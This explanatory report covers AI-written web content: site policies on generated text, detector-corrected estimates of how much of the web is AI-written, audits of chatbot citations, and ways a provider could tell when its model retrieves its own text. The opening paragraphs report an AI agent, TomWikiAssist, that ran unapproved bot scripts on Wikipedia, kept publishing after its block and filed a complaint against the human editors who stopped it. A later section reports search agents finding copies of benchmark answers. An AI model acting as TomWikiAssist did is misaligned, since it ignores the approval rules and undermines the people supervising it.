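Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, on condition that a person approves and supervises them. In March 2026, shortly before the ban on generated article text, it used this rule to stop an agent called TomWikiAssist, which had written several articles and edited other pages. Gizmodo reports that Wikipedia blocked the agent indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts, so nobody had to show that any particular sentence was generated or false.

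The block didn't stop the agent from publishing. On 12 March it admitted on its own blog that it had not applied for approval, and objected to how editors had handled the case. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it also filed a conduct complaint against human editors. Crawlers can index a blog just as they can a Wikipedia article, although search engines will probably give the blog less weight. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, told Reporters' Lab that "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day", and an agent blocked from one site can keep posting on others.

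Reddit and GitHub each have at least two sets of rules to check. Reddit's communities add their own rules to the site's, and a project's maintainers on GitHub can set conditions for contributions. An agent that replies to GitHub issues may therefore comply with GitHub's terms and still break the project's. Quillmere's maintainers could require outside agents to name their operator and to carry the same model label as the project's own agent.

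### Edited text, false alarms and a site's own AI

People edit most generated pages before putting them online, for example by correcting a heading, cutting a paragraph or adding a link. Stack Overflow forbids generated text no matter how much a person has changed it. Wikipedia's rule depends on whether the model contributed content, which only the editor may know. MSN accepts generated text once a person has approved it, and Google does not require approval.

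A person can meet these rules without checking the facts. The Quillmere blogger could read the tutorial, improve its style and publish it without running the command, and the text would still count as reviewed under MSN's definition. Review is good evidence that someone is responsible for the text and can be contacted about errors, but weaker evidence that the errors have been removed.

Even a good detector sometimes flags human work (the next section covers error rates). Wikipedia limits the damage by asking for further evidence and letting anyone who vouches for a page reverse its removal. Google's definition reduces the need for a detector, but its systems can still misjudge a page's value. Google also allows legitimate pages to return.

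The least obvious gap in these rules is the text that sites generate themselves. While Stack Overflow was telling users not to post generated answers, its owner began testing them. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experiment called Answer Assistant, meant to reduce the number of unanswered questions on the network's sites. An unanswered question is often a data void, so a generated answer may be the only one a search engine can find, and it carries the site's reputation for human expertise.

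Only the owner's judgement or pressure from users stops a site's own AI-writing feature. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began testing AI-generated summaries of articles and halted the test the same month after editors protested. Quora and Grokipedia publish generated text by policy, so only a search engine's rules, or another site's refusal to cite them, can limit how far that text spreads. Google applies its spam policies to its own properties in search results, but those policies are about manipulating Search, so an unintentional error in an AI Overview doesn't breach them.

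### Banning, labelling or judging quality

The best argument for a ban is that AI text takes less effort to write than to check. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, English Wikipedia adopted speedy deletion because editors need to be able to delete bogus pages as quickly as people generate them. With a ban, moderators don't have to refute every claim in a long and fluent answer. Stack Overflow also argues that anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can easily get one elsewhere. This argument is especially strong for a model that searches the site, because its own pasted answer gives it nothing it couldn't have written without searching.

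Bans on AI-written text seem worthwhile, despite their drawbacks, on the sites that AI search already cites often. Critics can reply that much generated text is accurate, and Wiki Education itself did not regard AI use as necessarily a problem if the facts were right. A ban also gives people a reason to hide their AI use, and the text that gets past it carries no label. Some of the rejected text will appear on blogs instead, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a self-hosted blog is much less likely to reach live answers.

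A disclosure rule keeps useful text and records where it came from. Of the three approaches, only this one would help an investigator recognise own-model text, and a search tool could use the labels to skip pages by its own model. But labels depend on honesty, and people who flood a site with generated answers have little reason to add them. Many labels also leave out the model or its version, which makes them too vague to help. Naming the chatbot doesn't make its answer correct, and Stack Overflow objected to incorrect answers.

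Judging pages only by quality avoids disputes over authorship. People write bad pages too, and the reader of a good page loses nothing if a model drafted it. Quality is also the only workable test for a search engine, which cannot ask every publisher how a page was made. But published quality rules mostly target high volume and bad motives, and a single sincere page with a wrong package name involves neither. The page is fluent and answers the question, and on a topic like Quillmere there are few other pages to compare it with. Checking the name against the package registry would quickly expose the error. Google's spam policies and Bing's guidelines are written to catch manipulation and neglect, so that check still falls to the blogger, the maintainers or the agent about to run the command.

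## Estimating how much of the web is AI-written

Sites and search engines don't publish counts of AI-written pages, so researchers estimate the share by running an AI-text detector on a sample of the web, usually from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public pages. The result can serve as a first guess at the pool share for a query when nobody has looked at the pages on that topic. Detectors don't show which model wrote a text, so the fraction of AI-written text that came from the agent's own model is unknown. Recent estimates range from 10% of all English pages to about half of new English articles, largely because the researchers counted different things.

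### Correcting a detector's raw count

A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Its sensitivity is the fraction of AI-written texts that it flags, so a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 misses one AI-written text in ten. Its specificity is the fraction of human-written texts that it leaves unflagged, so a detector with a specificity of 0.98 wrongly flags two human-written texts in a hundred. A stricter threshold raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.

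The flagged pages are a mixture of AI-written pages that the detector caught and human-written pages that it got wrong:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 27% of a sample. The true share of AI-written pages is then (0.27 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.88, or 28.4%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, that means 284 are AI-written. The detector catches about 256 of them and wrongly flags about 14 of the 716 human-written pages, for 270 flags in all.

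With a worse detector, the same 27% can mean something quite different:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if the detector flags 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 28.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 36.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 21.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 10.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 28.3% |

Misses lower the raw count relative to the true share, and false alarms raise it. In the last row these errors almost cancel, so a raw count can be about right even when the detector is poor. At a specificity of 0.73, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, so the formula gives zero.

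False alarms distort estimates most when AI-written text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives an example in which models wrote 5% of sites, and a detector flags all of those sites but also 1% of the human-written ones. About one in six flagged sites is then human-written.

Specificity is easier to measure, because people wrote almost everything that went online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any flag on those pages is probably a false alarm. To measure sensitivity, researchers need texts they know a model wrote. They usually generate these themselves, and the result depends on which models they use. He and Govindan use Binoculars, a free detector that measures roughly how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. In 2025 their method caught nearly all the test sites they had made with the AI website builder from Wix, a web-hosting company. After Wix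 overhauled the builder in September 2026, they generated 67 new sites, and the method caught none. It also missed every test site from five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. When they used Pangram's commercial detector instead, the method caught all the new Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars.

### The main estimates

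The most careful estimate for the web as a whole comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They drew 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, keeping only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They scored every page with an open version of Pangram, and also used Binoculars on pages containing English. They used flags on pages from before 2022 to measure false alarms, and collections of known AI-written text to measure sensitivity. A statistical model then estimated the error rates and the true share of AI-written pages together, which amounts to correcting for detector errors separately in groups of pages that differ in length, kind of site and language (English or any other).

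The model estimates that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true share lies in that range. Correcting for false alarms mattered because the open Pangram detector produced more of them on web pages than on test texts. The researchers had set its threshold to give 1% false alarms on test texts, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language.

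The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it leaves out most of the uncertainty about the assumptions. Changing other settings of the model kept the estimate between 22.3% and 24.2%. Assuming that the detectors' error rates had not changed since 2021 raised it to 27.7%, although that version fitted the data much worse. The estimate also rests almost entirely on one detector, because Binoculars contributed little. The denominator of the correction formula measures how much better than chance a detector does, and for Binoculars on pre-2022 pages its estimated value was between −0.06 and 0.04.

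Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) made a simpler count for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They ran the same open Pangram detector over 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of the pages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%.

Other studies cover only new websites. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English websites as they first appeared in the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted, and about half of those as fully generated. A study by He and Govindan found that 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl first archived in early 2026 had mostly AI-written informational text.

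Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) gives the highest figure, classifying 49.9% of new English articles in the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated. Graphite, where Druck and Smith work, sells search marketing services. It has published its classifications but not the articles' addresses, so outsiders can't run another detector on the same pages. Correcting for the average error rates from its tests of the detectors, about 1.7% false alarms and 1.1% misses, only lowers the figure to 49.6%. If those tests are wrong and the detectors actually missed one AI-written article in ten, the true share would be about 55%.

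| Study | What it counts | Sample | Detector | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text | 5.1 million pages over 71 snapshots, all languages | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | August 2026 | 23.6% (22.9–24.4%) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages written or substantially edited by AI | 10,000 English pages per snapshot | Open Pangram, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10%, no interval |
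| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | One page per English site | Commercial Pangram, uncorrected | Mid-2025 | About 35%, no interval |
| He and Govindan | New sites with mostly AI-written text | 2,839 English sites from that period | Binoculars on 15 pages per site | Early 2026 | 20.9%, a lower bound |
| Graphite | New articles, primarily AI-generated | 55,400 English articles, 2020–2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9%, no interval |

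### Why the figures differ

Estimates depend most on the age of the pages sampled. A sample of all pages includes many from before 2022, which ChatGPT can't have written. This is why Bestvater and colleagues got 10% for all pages and 35% for newer ones in the same snapshot. But according to the Pew Research Center's methodology page, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset. Blogs and news sites probably date their pages more often than shops do.

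Estimates also depend on whether they count articles, pages or whole sites. Graphite counted only dated pages that their publishers had marked up as articles. This leaves out shop pages, forums and company home pages, but keeps the posts that agencies generate in bulk to attract visitors from search. The study by He and Govindan counted each site once. They found 18 sites that shared one advertising account, each covering a narrow topic such as eggs and crediting its articles to an invented author. Together these sites have more than 290,000 pages, but they add only 18 to a count of sites.

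A count of AI-dominated sites also misses many that changed over time, because a site with ten years of human-written posts and one year of generated posts can still count as human. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. In 14% of them, the newer pages scored as markedly more AI-like. After shuffling the dates at random, they found this in only about 1% of sites.

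Estimates also depend on how much AI involvement researchers require before they count a page as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues include pages that a model only edited, while He and Govindan tried to exclude text that a person wrote and a model polished. This difference matters for a retrieval feedback loop because an edited page mostly contains a person's claims in a model's wording, whereas a fully generated page also contains the model's choice of facts and its mistakes. Half of Dolezal and colleagues' 35%, or roughly 17%, may therefore be the better guide to how many new sites could contain a model's own errors.

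The hardest gap to explain is between two studies that used the same archive and detector in the same summer. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues included only the 58% of archived pages that had enough text, which left out login and navigation pages that are rarely AI-written. They calculate that without this filter the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, still above 10%. Their version of the detector also seems to have flagged pages more readily, since its false-alarm rate on old English-only pages was 4.5%, against about 1% in Bestvater and colleagues' study. Finally, the 10% is not corrected for detector errors. If the detector raised 1% false alarms and missed 28% of AI-written pages, as it did on one of Visokay and colleagues'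 test collections, the true share would be nearly 13%.

An average for the whole web hides large differences between its parts. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI-written share is 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Their estimate is 27.5% for the group of sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, which includes small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% for the best-linked group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. They estimate 17.0% for pages with no English, but this figure is less reliable because the detector caught only 36% of the non-English AI-written texts in the tests.

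Reading all twelve pages about Quillmere in the index would take an afternoon and give a better estimate of how many are AI-written than general figures for the web. Without reading them, the best starting point is the range for new pages, roughly 35% to 50%, because the library is recent and tutorials about it are mostly English articles.

### Whether growth is speeding up or has levelled off

Visokay and colleagues report that the AI-written share of the web grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, then stayed near 50% for the five quarters to early 2026.

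These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Graphite measured what people publish each quarter, while Visokay and colleagues measured everything the crawler finds, including old pages. Suppose a web of 100 pages, 10 of them AI-written, gains 20 pages a year, half of them AI-written. The AI-written share of the whole web would rise from 10% to 16.7% after one year, 21.4% after two and 25% after three, even though the share among new pages stays at 50%.

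The yearly gains in this example shrink, though, from 6.7 points to 4.8 and then 3.6. A plateau in new articles can explain why the total keeps rising, but not why it would rise faster. A faster rise would require a change outside Graphite's sample. AI use may still be spreading on pages that aren't articles, or in other languages. Growth on pages that mix English with another language rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year, the largest jump of any language group. People may also be using models more for light editing, which Visokay and colleagues count and Graphite mostly doesn't.

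Detector errors could also explain either trend. In He and Govindan's data, the share of new sites with mostly AI-written text peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and then fell. They suspect that Binoculars misses text from newer models, and their tests with the new Wix builder support this. Graphite's plateau could have the same cause, but this is less likely because each of its three detectors missed under 5% of test articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Those articles were all generated from short summaries with a fixed prompt, and Graphite did not test drafts that a person had edited.

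The estimated acceleration depends on what is assumed about false alarms. Visokay and colleagues' main model lets the detectors' error rates shift once, after 2021, and then holds them constant. In a pilot on a smaller sample, they let specificity drift gradually instead. The model then attributed the recent rise in flags to more false alarms, and the estimated AI-written share declined towards the end, finishing between 9% and 22% depending on how much drift they allowed. Both versions fitted the pilot data about equally well. The researchers chose the single shift because a model with freely drifting specificity can attribute any real increase to false alarms. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that specificity stayed constant. It could have fallen if, for example, people had started writing more like chatbots.

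The Pew figures also point to faster growth. Among .com pages, the flagged share was 5.5% in the first half of 2025, 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in 2026. This is only weak confirmation, because Pew used the same open detector and any drift in it would affect these figures too. The Pew researchers also checked seven of the snapshots with Pangram's commercial model, which showed a rise over time as well. It seems safe to conclude that the AI-written share of all pages is still growing. The claim that growth has nearly doubled in speed is much less certain, and testing it would require a large sample of recent pages known to be human-written.

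### Search results compared with the web

Search results could contain a larger share of AI-written pages than a random sample of the web, because many publishers of such pages write for search engines, or a smaller share, because search engines filter out spam. He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* They entered the titles of 2,000 wikiHow how-to guides into Bing and collected the sites in the top 20 results. Their method flagged 1,019 of the 10,232 sites with enough text to classify, or about 10%. It flagged 451 of the 10,479 sites in a random sample from Common Crawl, or about 4%.

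False alarms don't explain the gap. The method wrongly flagged 1.2% of sites that Common Crawl had archived only before ChatGPT's release. If the method missed no AI-written sites, correcting for false alarms lowers the two figures to 8.8% and 3.1%, which makes the ratio between them slightly larger.

Dates explain much more of the gap. The Bing searches took place in 2025, while the random sample went back to 2020 and so included many sites from before ChatGPT. Among the random sites that Common Crawl first archived in 2024 or 2025, the method flagged 10.1%, about the same as in Bing. The 2026 follow-up by He and Govindan found the same pattern with a better classifier and 10,000 queries. The classifier flagged 13.6% of the sites in Bing's results and 7.3% of a random sample covering 2020 to 2026, a difference they attribute mainly to the dates.

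Comparing search results with only the newest sites isn't fair either, because two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some publishers had switched to generated text, and others had taken over dormant addresses, such as HackySackGame.com, which showed only a placeholder page in 2013 and later hosted injury advice. A fair test would compare Bing's results with a random sample of all sites online in the same months. Without that test, the evidence doesn't show that Bing favours AI-written sites.

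There is better evidence that Bing did little to rank AI-dominated sites lower. Their median rank in the follow-up was 12, against 11 for other sites. The top ten results included an AI-dominated site for 44% of queries, and the top twenty did for 64%. These percentages are minimums because fewer than a third of the sites in the results had enough usable pages to classify, and the detector misses text from newer models. The searches ended in August 2025, before Microsoft rewrote Bing's rules on large-scale generated content. The queries were how-to questions, which may attract more generated pages than other topics do.

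Graphite, however, says that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, based on a separate study it ran, and suggests that publishers stopped increasing their output for this reason. Both findings could be correct, since Google may well filter more strictly than Bing did in 2025. The AI-written share of the sources that chatbots cite needs to be measured separately.

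## Measuring how often a system reads text written by its own model

Researchers outside the AI companies can't see every page a chatbot reads, but they can see the pages it cites. They usually ask the chatbot a set of questions, download the cited pages and run an AI-text detector on them to estimate what share is AI-written. Most published figures are between 10% and 43%. None of these figures shows what share the chatbot's own model wrote, so any figure for that share is still an estimate.

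### What share of cited pages is AI-written

In the most fully documented audit, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The politics and health questions came from a collection of queries that people asked search-enabled chatbots in 2025, and the environment questions came from users of a climate chatbot. The researchers used the services' ordinary websites because answers from the APIs can differ from what users see.

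The four services cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram classified 3,056 of these, or 16%, as AI-written. By service, the figure was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The service percentages are roughly the flagged pages divided by all the pages a service cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract, so they understate the share among readable pages. For example, ChatGPT cited 10,453 pages, and Pangram flagged 765 of them. If 73% of ChatGPT's pages were readable, as in the whole set, Pangram flagged about 10% of the readable ones.

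Most of the flagged pages came from sites the chatbots rarely cited. The 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of them. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages, 35 of 78 from the Times of India, and all 62 from iere.org. Of the 1,754 sites with at least one flagged page, two-thirds had exactly one. The researchers also checked 200 flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none, so page labels would not have helped them identify the model.

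The 16% estimate is probably too low. Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human-written texts and all 200 texts that the researchers had generated. But on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero about 30%. If all 105 were AI-written, which the researchers could not confirm, correcting for detector errors raises the estimate to about 23%.

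Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, ran it on the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited for 29,000 real search queries about health, finance, law and politics. Lambert, the company's marketing director, reports the results in *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*. The detector classified 10.4% of the cited pages as AI-written and 74.4% as human-written. It could not classify the other 15.2%, mostly because they had too little text or the link was broken. Without those pages, the AI-written share is 12.3%.

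About half of the cited pages (52%) did not appear among the top 100 ordinary results for the same query. Of these, 12.8% were AI-written, compared with 7.7% of the cited pages that did appear.

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after controlling for search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results. Google's system may find such pages through further searches of its own, and if so, an auditor can't tell what it read from the ordinary results. The paper is not an independent check on Originality.ai's figure, because one of its four researchers, Jonathan Gillham, founded the company, and both studies drew their queries from the same public dataset.

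*AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* (Ong, 2025) reports a much larger count by Ahrefs, which also sells a detector. Ahrefs took the top three links cited in AI Overviews on a million results pages and ran its detector on the 500,000 linked pages that were in its database. The detector classified 3.6% as entirely AI-written, 8.6% as entirely human-written and 87.8% as a mixture.

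The highest figures for ChatGPT come from Druck and Smith, who collected the pages it cited for about a thousand questions in January 2026 and again in June. GPTZero classified 38.9% of the pages as AI-written in January and 42.7% in June. The January figure equals the rate at which the model cited its own articles in their simulation, but only by coincidence. The confidence intervals are about one percentage point either way, but they account only for sampling error, not detector errors.

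| Audit | Service and questions | Detector, and what counts as AI-written | AI-written share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four chatbots; politics, health, environment | Pangram, "likely" or "highly likely" AI | About 16% |
| Lambert | AI Overviews; health, finance, law, politics | Originality.ai's own, AI-generated | 10.4% |
| Ong | AI Overviews; top three links | Ahrefs' own, entirely AI | 3.6% |
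| Druck and Smith | ChatGPT; mostly "best X" questions | GPTZero, AI or mixed | 38.9%, then 42.7% |

### Why the audits disagree

Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions asked. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for comparisons of products, places or people, such as the best restaurants in a city. In January, 41.1% of ChatGPT's references for these questions were AI-written, compared with 20.6% for other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Marketers generate "best X" lists in bulk, whereas questions about vaccines often lead to official pages. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites went to government sites.

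The two ChatGPT figures still differ by about a factor of two after adjustment. Counting only readable pages raises the lower one from 7.3% to about 10%, and leaving out the comparison questions lowers the higher one from 38.9% to 20.6%. The choice of detector is unlikely to explain the gap, since Pangram and GPTZero missed nearly the same share of articles in the field test, although they disagreed on 19 of the 105. Druck and Smith counted pages that GPTZero labelled as mixed, which would raise their figure. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out pages that Pangram labelled "possibly AI", but these were only 1.4% of the total. The remaining gap may come from differences in subject matter or search dates.

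The definition of an AI-written page can affect the result even more than the questions do. In the Ahrefs data, 3.6% of cited pages were entirely AI-written. The figure rises to 11.5% if pages more than 70% AI-written are included, to 36.2% if the threshold is 40%, and to 91.4% if any AI text counts. The title of Ong's article depends on the loosest of these definitions, because entirely human-written pages outnumber entirely AI-written ones by more than two to one.

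Ong suggests that AI Overviews may favour AI text, because Ahrefs had found some AI text in only 74% of new web pages. But Ahrefs' detector also found some in 86.5% of top-ranking pages, so search ranking could explain most of the difference between cited pages and new ones. Citation order within the Overviews had almost no correlation (0.017) with the amount of AI text on a page.

Three of the four audits in the table come from companies with something to sell. Originality.ai and Ahrefs sell detectors, which seem more useful if AI text is common. Graphite, the search marketing firm behind Druck and Smith's figures, supplied some of the questions from its own prompt-tracking tool. Their figures may still be right, and the lowest one comes from a company that sells a detector. But these commercial interests are a reason to give more weight to the Northwestern University audit by Allaham and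 Diakopoulos, which reports its detector's failures in the field.

### Pages that a model reads but does not cite

Citations are an incomplete record of what went into a model's context, and an outsider cannot run a detector on an uncited page without knowing its address.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% of answers from models in search mode gave no citations. The logs showed no web search for 15.6% of the answers, although they may not have disclosed every search. An answer without citations may therefore come from the model's weights alone, in which case there was no exposure, or from pages that nobody outside the company can identify.

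A citation also doesn't prove that the answer used the page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which covers AI Overviews on medical questions, estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Separately, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. The unsupported material could have come from the model's weights or from a page the Overview did not cite. Counting citations to pages written by the system's own model could therefore miss some pages that shaped the answer and include others that did not.

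Even the number of citations per answer varies between studies. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted an average of 14.7 for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers 90 days of answers, ChatGPT cited 2.0 different pages per answer, Gemini 10.1 and Perplexity 0.3. Perplexity gave no citations in 96% of its answers. The two studies used different questions and may have accessed the services differently.

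### Identifying the model that wrote a page

There are several ways to find out whether a chatbot's own model wrote a page it cites, but the better ones need data that only a provider or an agent's operator has.

The simplest method is to go by the page's address. A page on Grokipedia probably contains text by Grok, so an auditor can count citations of the site without a detector. Law counted 356,200 citations by March 2026, most of them from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Ahrefs found references to Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers from 9.5 million prompts (roughly one in 1,100) and in 567 AI Overviews from 120 million (about one in 210,000) (Hart, 2026, *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*). The method can therefore detect very low rates, but these counts concern models reading another company's text.

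Grokipedia did not make Law's ranking, where the last site had a 0.3% share, so its share of Grok's citations is roughly 0.3% at most. If each citation had a 0.3% chance of being a Grokipedia page, an answer with ten citations would include one about 3% of the time. This estimate excludes anything Grok has written on other sites.

#### Attribution classifiers

An attribution classifier detects AI-written text and names the model that wrote it. Ong says the Ahrefs detector does this but gives no accuracy figure for it. Building such a classifier requires sample text from every model whose writing might turn up, including recent releases. If a model is missing from the training samples, the classifier may attribute that model's text to a known model with a similar style.

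As with ordinary detectors, false alarms matter most when the true share is small. Suppose a model wrote 50 of 1,000 AI-written pages, and a classifier recognises 90% of those 50 but wrongly attributes 5% of the other 950 to the model. It then attributes about 93 pages to the model, 45 correctly and about 48 wrongly. The correction for detector errors can recover the true share only if somebody has measured the error rates on ordinary web pages, including edited ones.

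#### Statistical watermarks

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern that the provider adds while the model generates text. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A human-written text of 400 words would contain about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 240 is four standard deviations above that average, and a count that high occurs by chance in about one in 30,000 human-written texts.

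Editing weakens the watermark. If someone rewrites half of the text, the count falls to about 220 or lower, and one human-written text in 44 reaches 220 by chance. A provider that scans millions of retrieved pages can't use a threshold that low without correcting for false alarms. Short passages are also hard to watermark. The model has almost no choice of words when it writes the wrong command in the Quillmere tutorial, `pip install quillmere-tools`, so someone who copies only that command copies the error without the watermark.

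Google has watermarked text from its Gemini app since 2024 with a system called SynthID, so it is well placed to check whether the pages AI Overviews retrieves contain text by its own models. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark but had not released it, and warned that rewording with another model could defeat it. A watermark can distinguish a model's own text from text by other versions in the same family only if the provider changes the key with each version.

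#### Matching pages against stored outputs

Providers store many of their models' answers, at least for a time. They could break each answer into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words, store a short code for each sequence, and look for the same codes in every page that their search tool retrieves. A match would identify the exact model version, and the method would also work on older text, which has no watermark.

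The method can still work after light editing. If an editor changes one word in ten at random, an eight-word sequence survives with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%. A 1,000-word article contains 993 such sequences, so more than 400 would still match. If the editor changes one word in three, only about 4% survive, and a full paraphrase could leave none. A match may also occur because the model quoted a page that already existed, so the provider has to check that the answer is older than the page. The provider also can't match answers that it has deleted or promised customers not to keep, and some users would object to the comparison.

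In a weaker version that Druck and Smith suggest, an outsider could ask the model the question that the page answers and compare its answer with the page. They expect this to be harder than ordinary AI detection. Models from different companies can give similar answers, and a person who followed a chatbot's suggestions could also produce a close match.

None of the audits cites a provider's figure for how often its products retrieve text written by its own models, and probably no provider has published one. OpenAI, Google and xAI have both the retrieval logs and their models' outputs, so each could estimate this rate from a sample of searches without releasing any user's conversation.

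#### Planted marker pages

A researcher can also publish pages generated by a known model, each with an invented phrase that appears nowhere else, and then ask other instances of that model about the pages' topics. If the phrase turns up in an answer, the instance has probably read the page. Liu and colleagues' experiment with an invented concept was similar, but it did not test each service on its own text.

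Marker pages can show whether a particular text can reach a system, but not how often text written by the system's own model reaches it in ordinary use. Researchers would learn more by having several models write about the same real topic, posting the pages on similar accounts and comparing how often each service retrieves its own model's page. They would have to take the pages down afterwards to avoid leaving more model-written text on the web.

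#### Counts from agent logs

An agent's operator can sometimes log every page that a search returns, whether or not the agent cites it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) used such logs to check whether agents were looking up the answers to their tests. They ran three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, then used a simple text search to find copies of the test in the logs that came from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. On two other tests, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 4.2%.

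The same procedure would work for own-model text if the operator had a list of it. Quillmere's maintainers could save everything their agent publishes, log the full text of every page it retrieves, and search the logs for the saved sentences. This would reliably count how often the agent reads its own project's output, but it would miss text that the same model wrote for other people. The log may also be incomplete, because some search tools give the operator only addresses or short extracts.

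If the maintainers check 100 searches and find no own-model pages, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no hits about 5% of the time. Text matching gives only a lower bound on the rate. Han and colleagues found that the agents did worse when they could only use pages from before a test's release, which suggests that some later pages outside Hugging Face had also helped them.

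### Estimating the chance of retrieving own-model text

Without a measurement, the best one can do is to multiply the AI-written share by a guess at how much of it came from the same model. Let *a* be the AI-written share of sources, *m* the fraction of those by the model that is now reading, and *n* the number of sources per answer. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one of them is own-model text is

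1 − (1 − a × m)ⁿ

If the AI-written share of web text (*a*) is Allaham and Diakopoulos's 16%, and 30% of that text comes from the system's own model (*m*), then a × m is 4.8%. The chance that at least one of ten sources was written by the system's own model is then 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39%. With Druck and Smith's 42.7% for June 2026, a × m is 12.8% and the chance is about 75%. The AI-written shares are measurements, though for different questions. Ten is a round number near the middle of the published averages for sources, and the 30% is an assumption with no data behind it.

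| AI-written share of sources | Assumed fraction by the same model | Sources per answer | Chance of at least one own-model source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 30% | 10 | 39% |
| 42.7% | 30% | 10 | 75% |
| 23% (corrected for missed pages) | 30% | 10 | 51% |
| 16% | 5% | 10 | 8% |
| 42.7% | 5% | 10 | 19% |
| 16% | 30% | 2 | 9% |
| 16% | 30% | 15 | 52% |
| 16% | 5% | 50 | 33% |

The result depends most on *m*, the least certain input. Lowering *m* from 30% to 5% cuts the chance from 39% to 8%, and the audits don't rule out either value. For the most widely used product, 30% may be reasonable if the count includes text from earlier versions, but it looks high for a strict count of own-model text. Almost nothing on the web comes from a model on the day it is released, and its share can grow only as people publish its output. If the company replaces the model a few months later, that text then counts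 as same-family text. For a company whose models few people use to write web pages, even 5% may be too high.

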